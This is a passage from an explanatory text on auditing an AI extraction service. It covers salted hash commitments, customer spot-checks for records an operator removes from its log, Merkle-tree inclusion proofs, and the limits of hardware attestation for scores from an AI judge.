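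If the hashes match, the auditor knows the operator hashed this lease and these values at the time, and can check whether the judge scored them correctly. The random number prevents the guessing attack described earlier, because nobody can test likely dates or rents without it. The loan applicant could use the same method to show which rent the extractor returned, if the bank kept the answer and the number.

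Customers can also help detect missing records. Suppose an operator removes 200 failed requests from a day's 10,000, which raises its success rate from 82.1% to 83.8%. If customers check whether 100 randomly chosen requests appear in the log, there is an 87% chance that at least one is missing. These checks can be quick if the operator arranges the hashes in a tree, where each hash combines the two below it. A customer can then confirm that one record is among 10,000 with about 14 hashes.

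Once every copy of the lease is gone, the second hash can't show what the lease said, whether the extracted rent was right, or whether the judge scored it fairly. The log would look the same if the operator had hashed random data instead of leases. CORDE's disclosure log avoids this problem because it keeps the full text of each disclosure.

Attestation could partly make up for the missing prompts and documents. Sealed hardware could sign each score to show that an approved judge program produced it. The auditor would then know that the operator hadn't invented the score, and could test the same judge on public contracts or donated leases. But the signature wouldn't show that the score was right, because the hardware would also sign a score of 0.91 for an answer that misread the rent in a lease.
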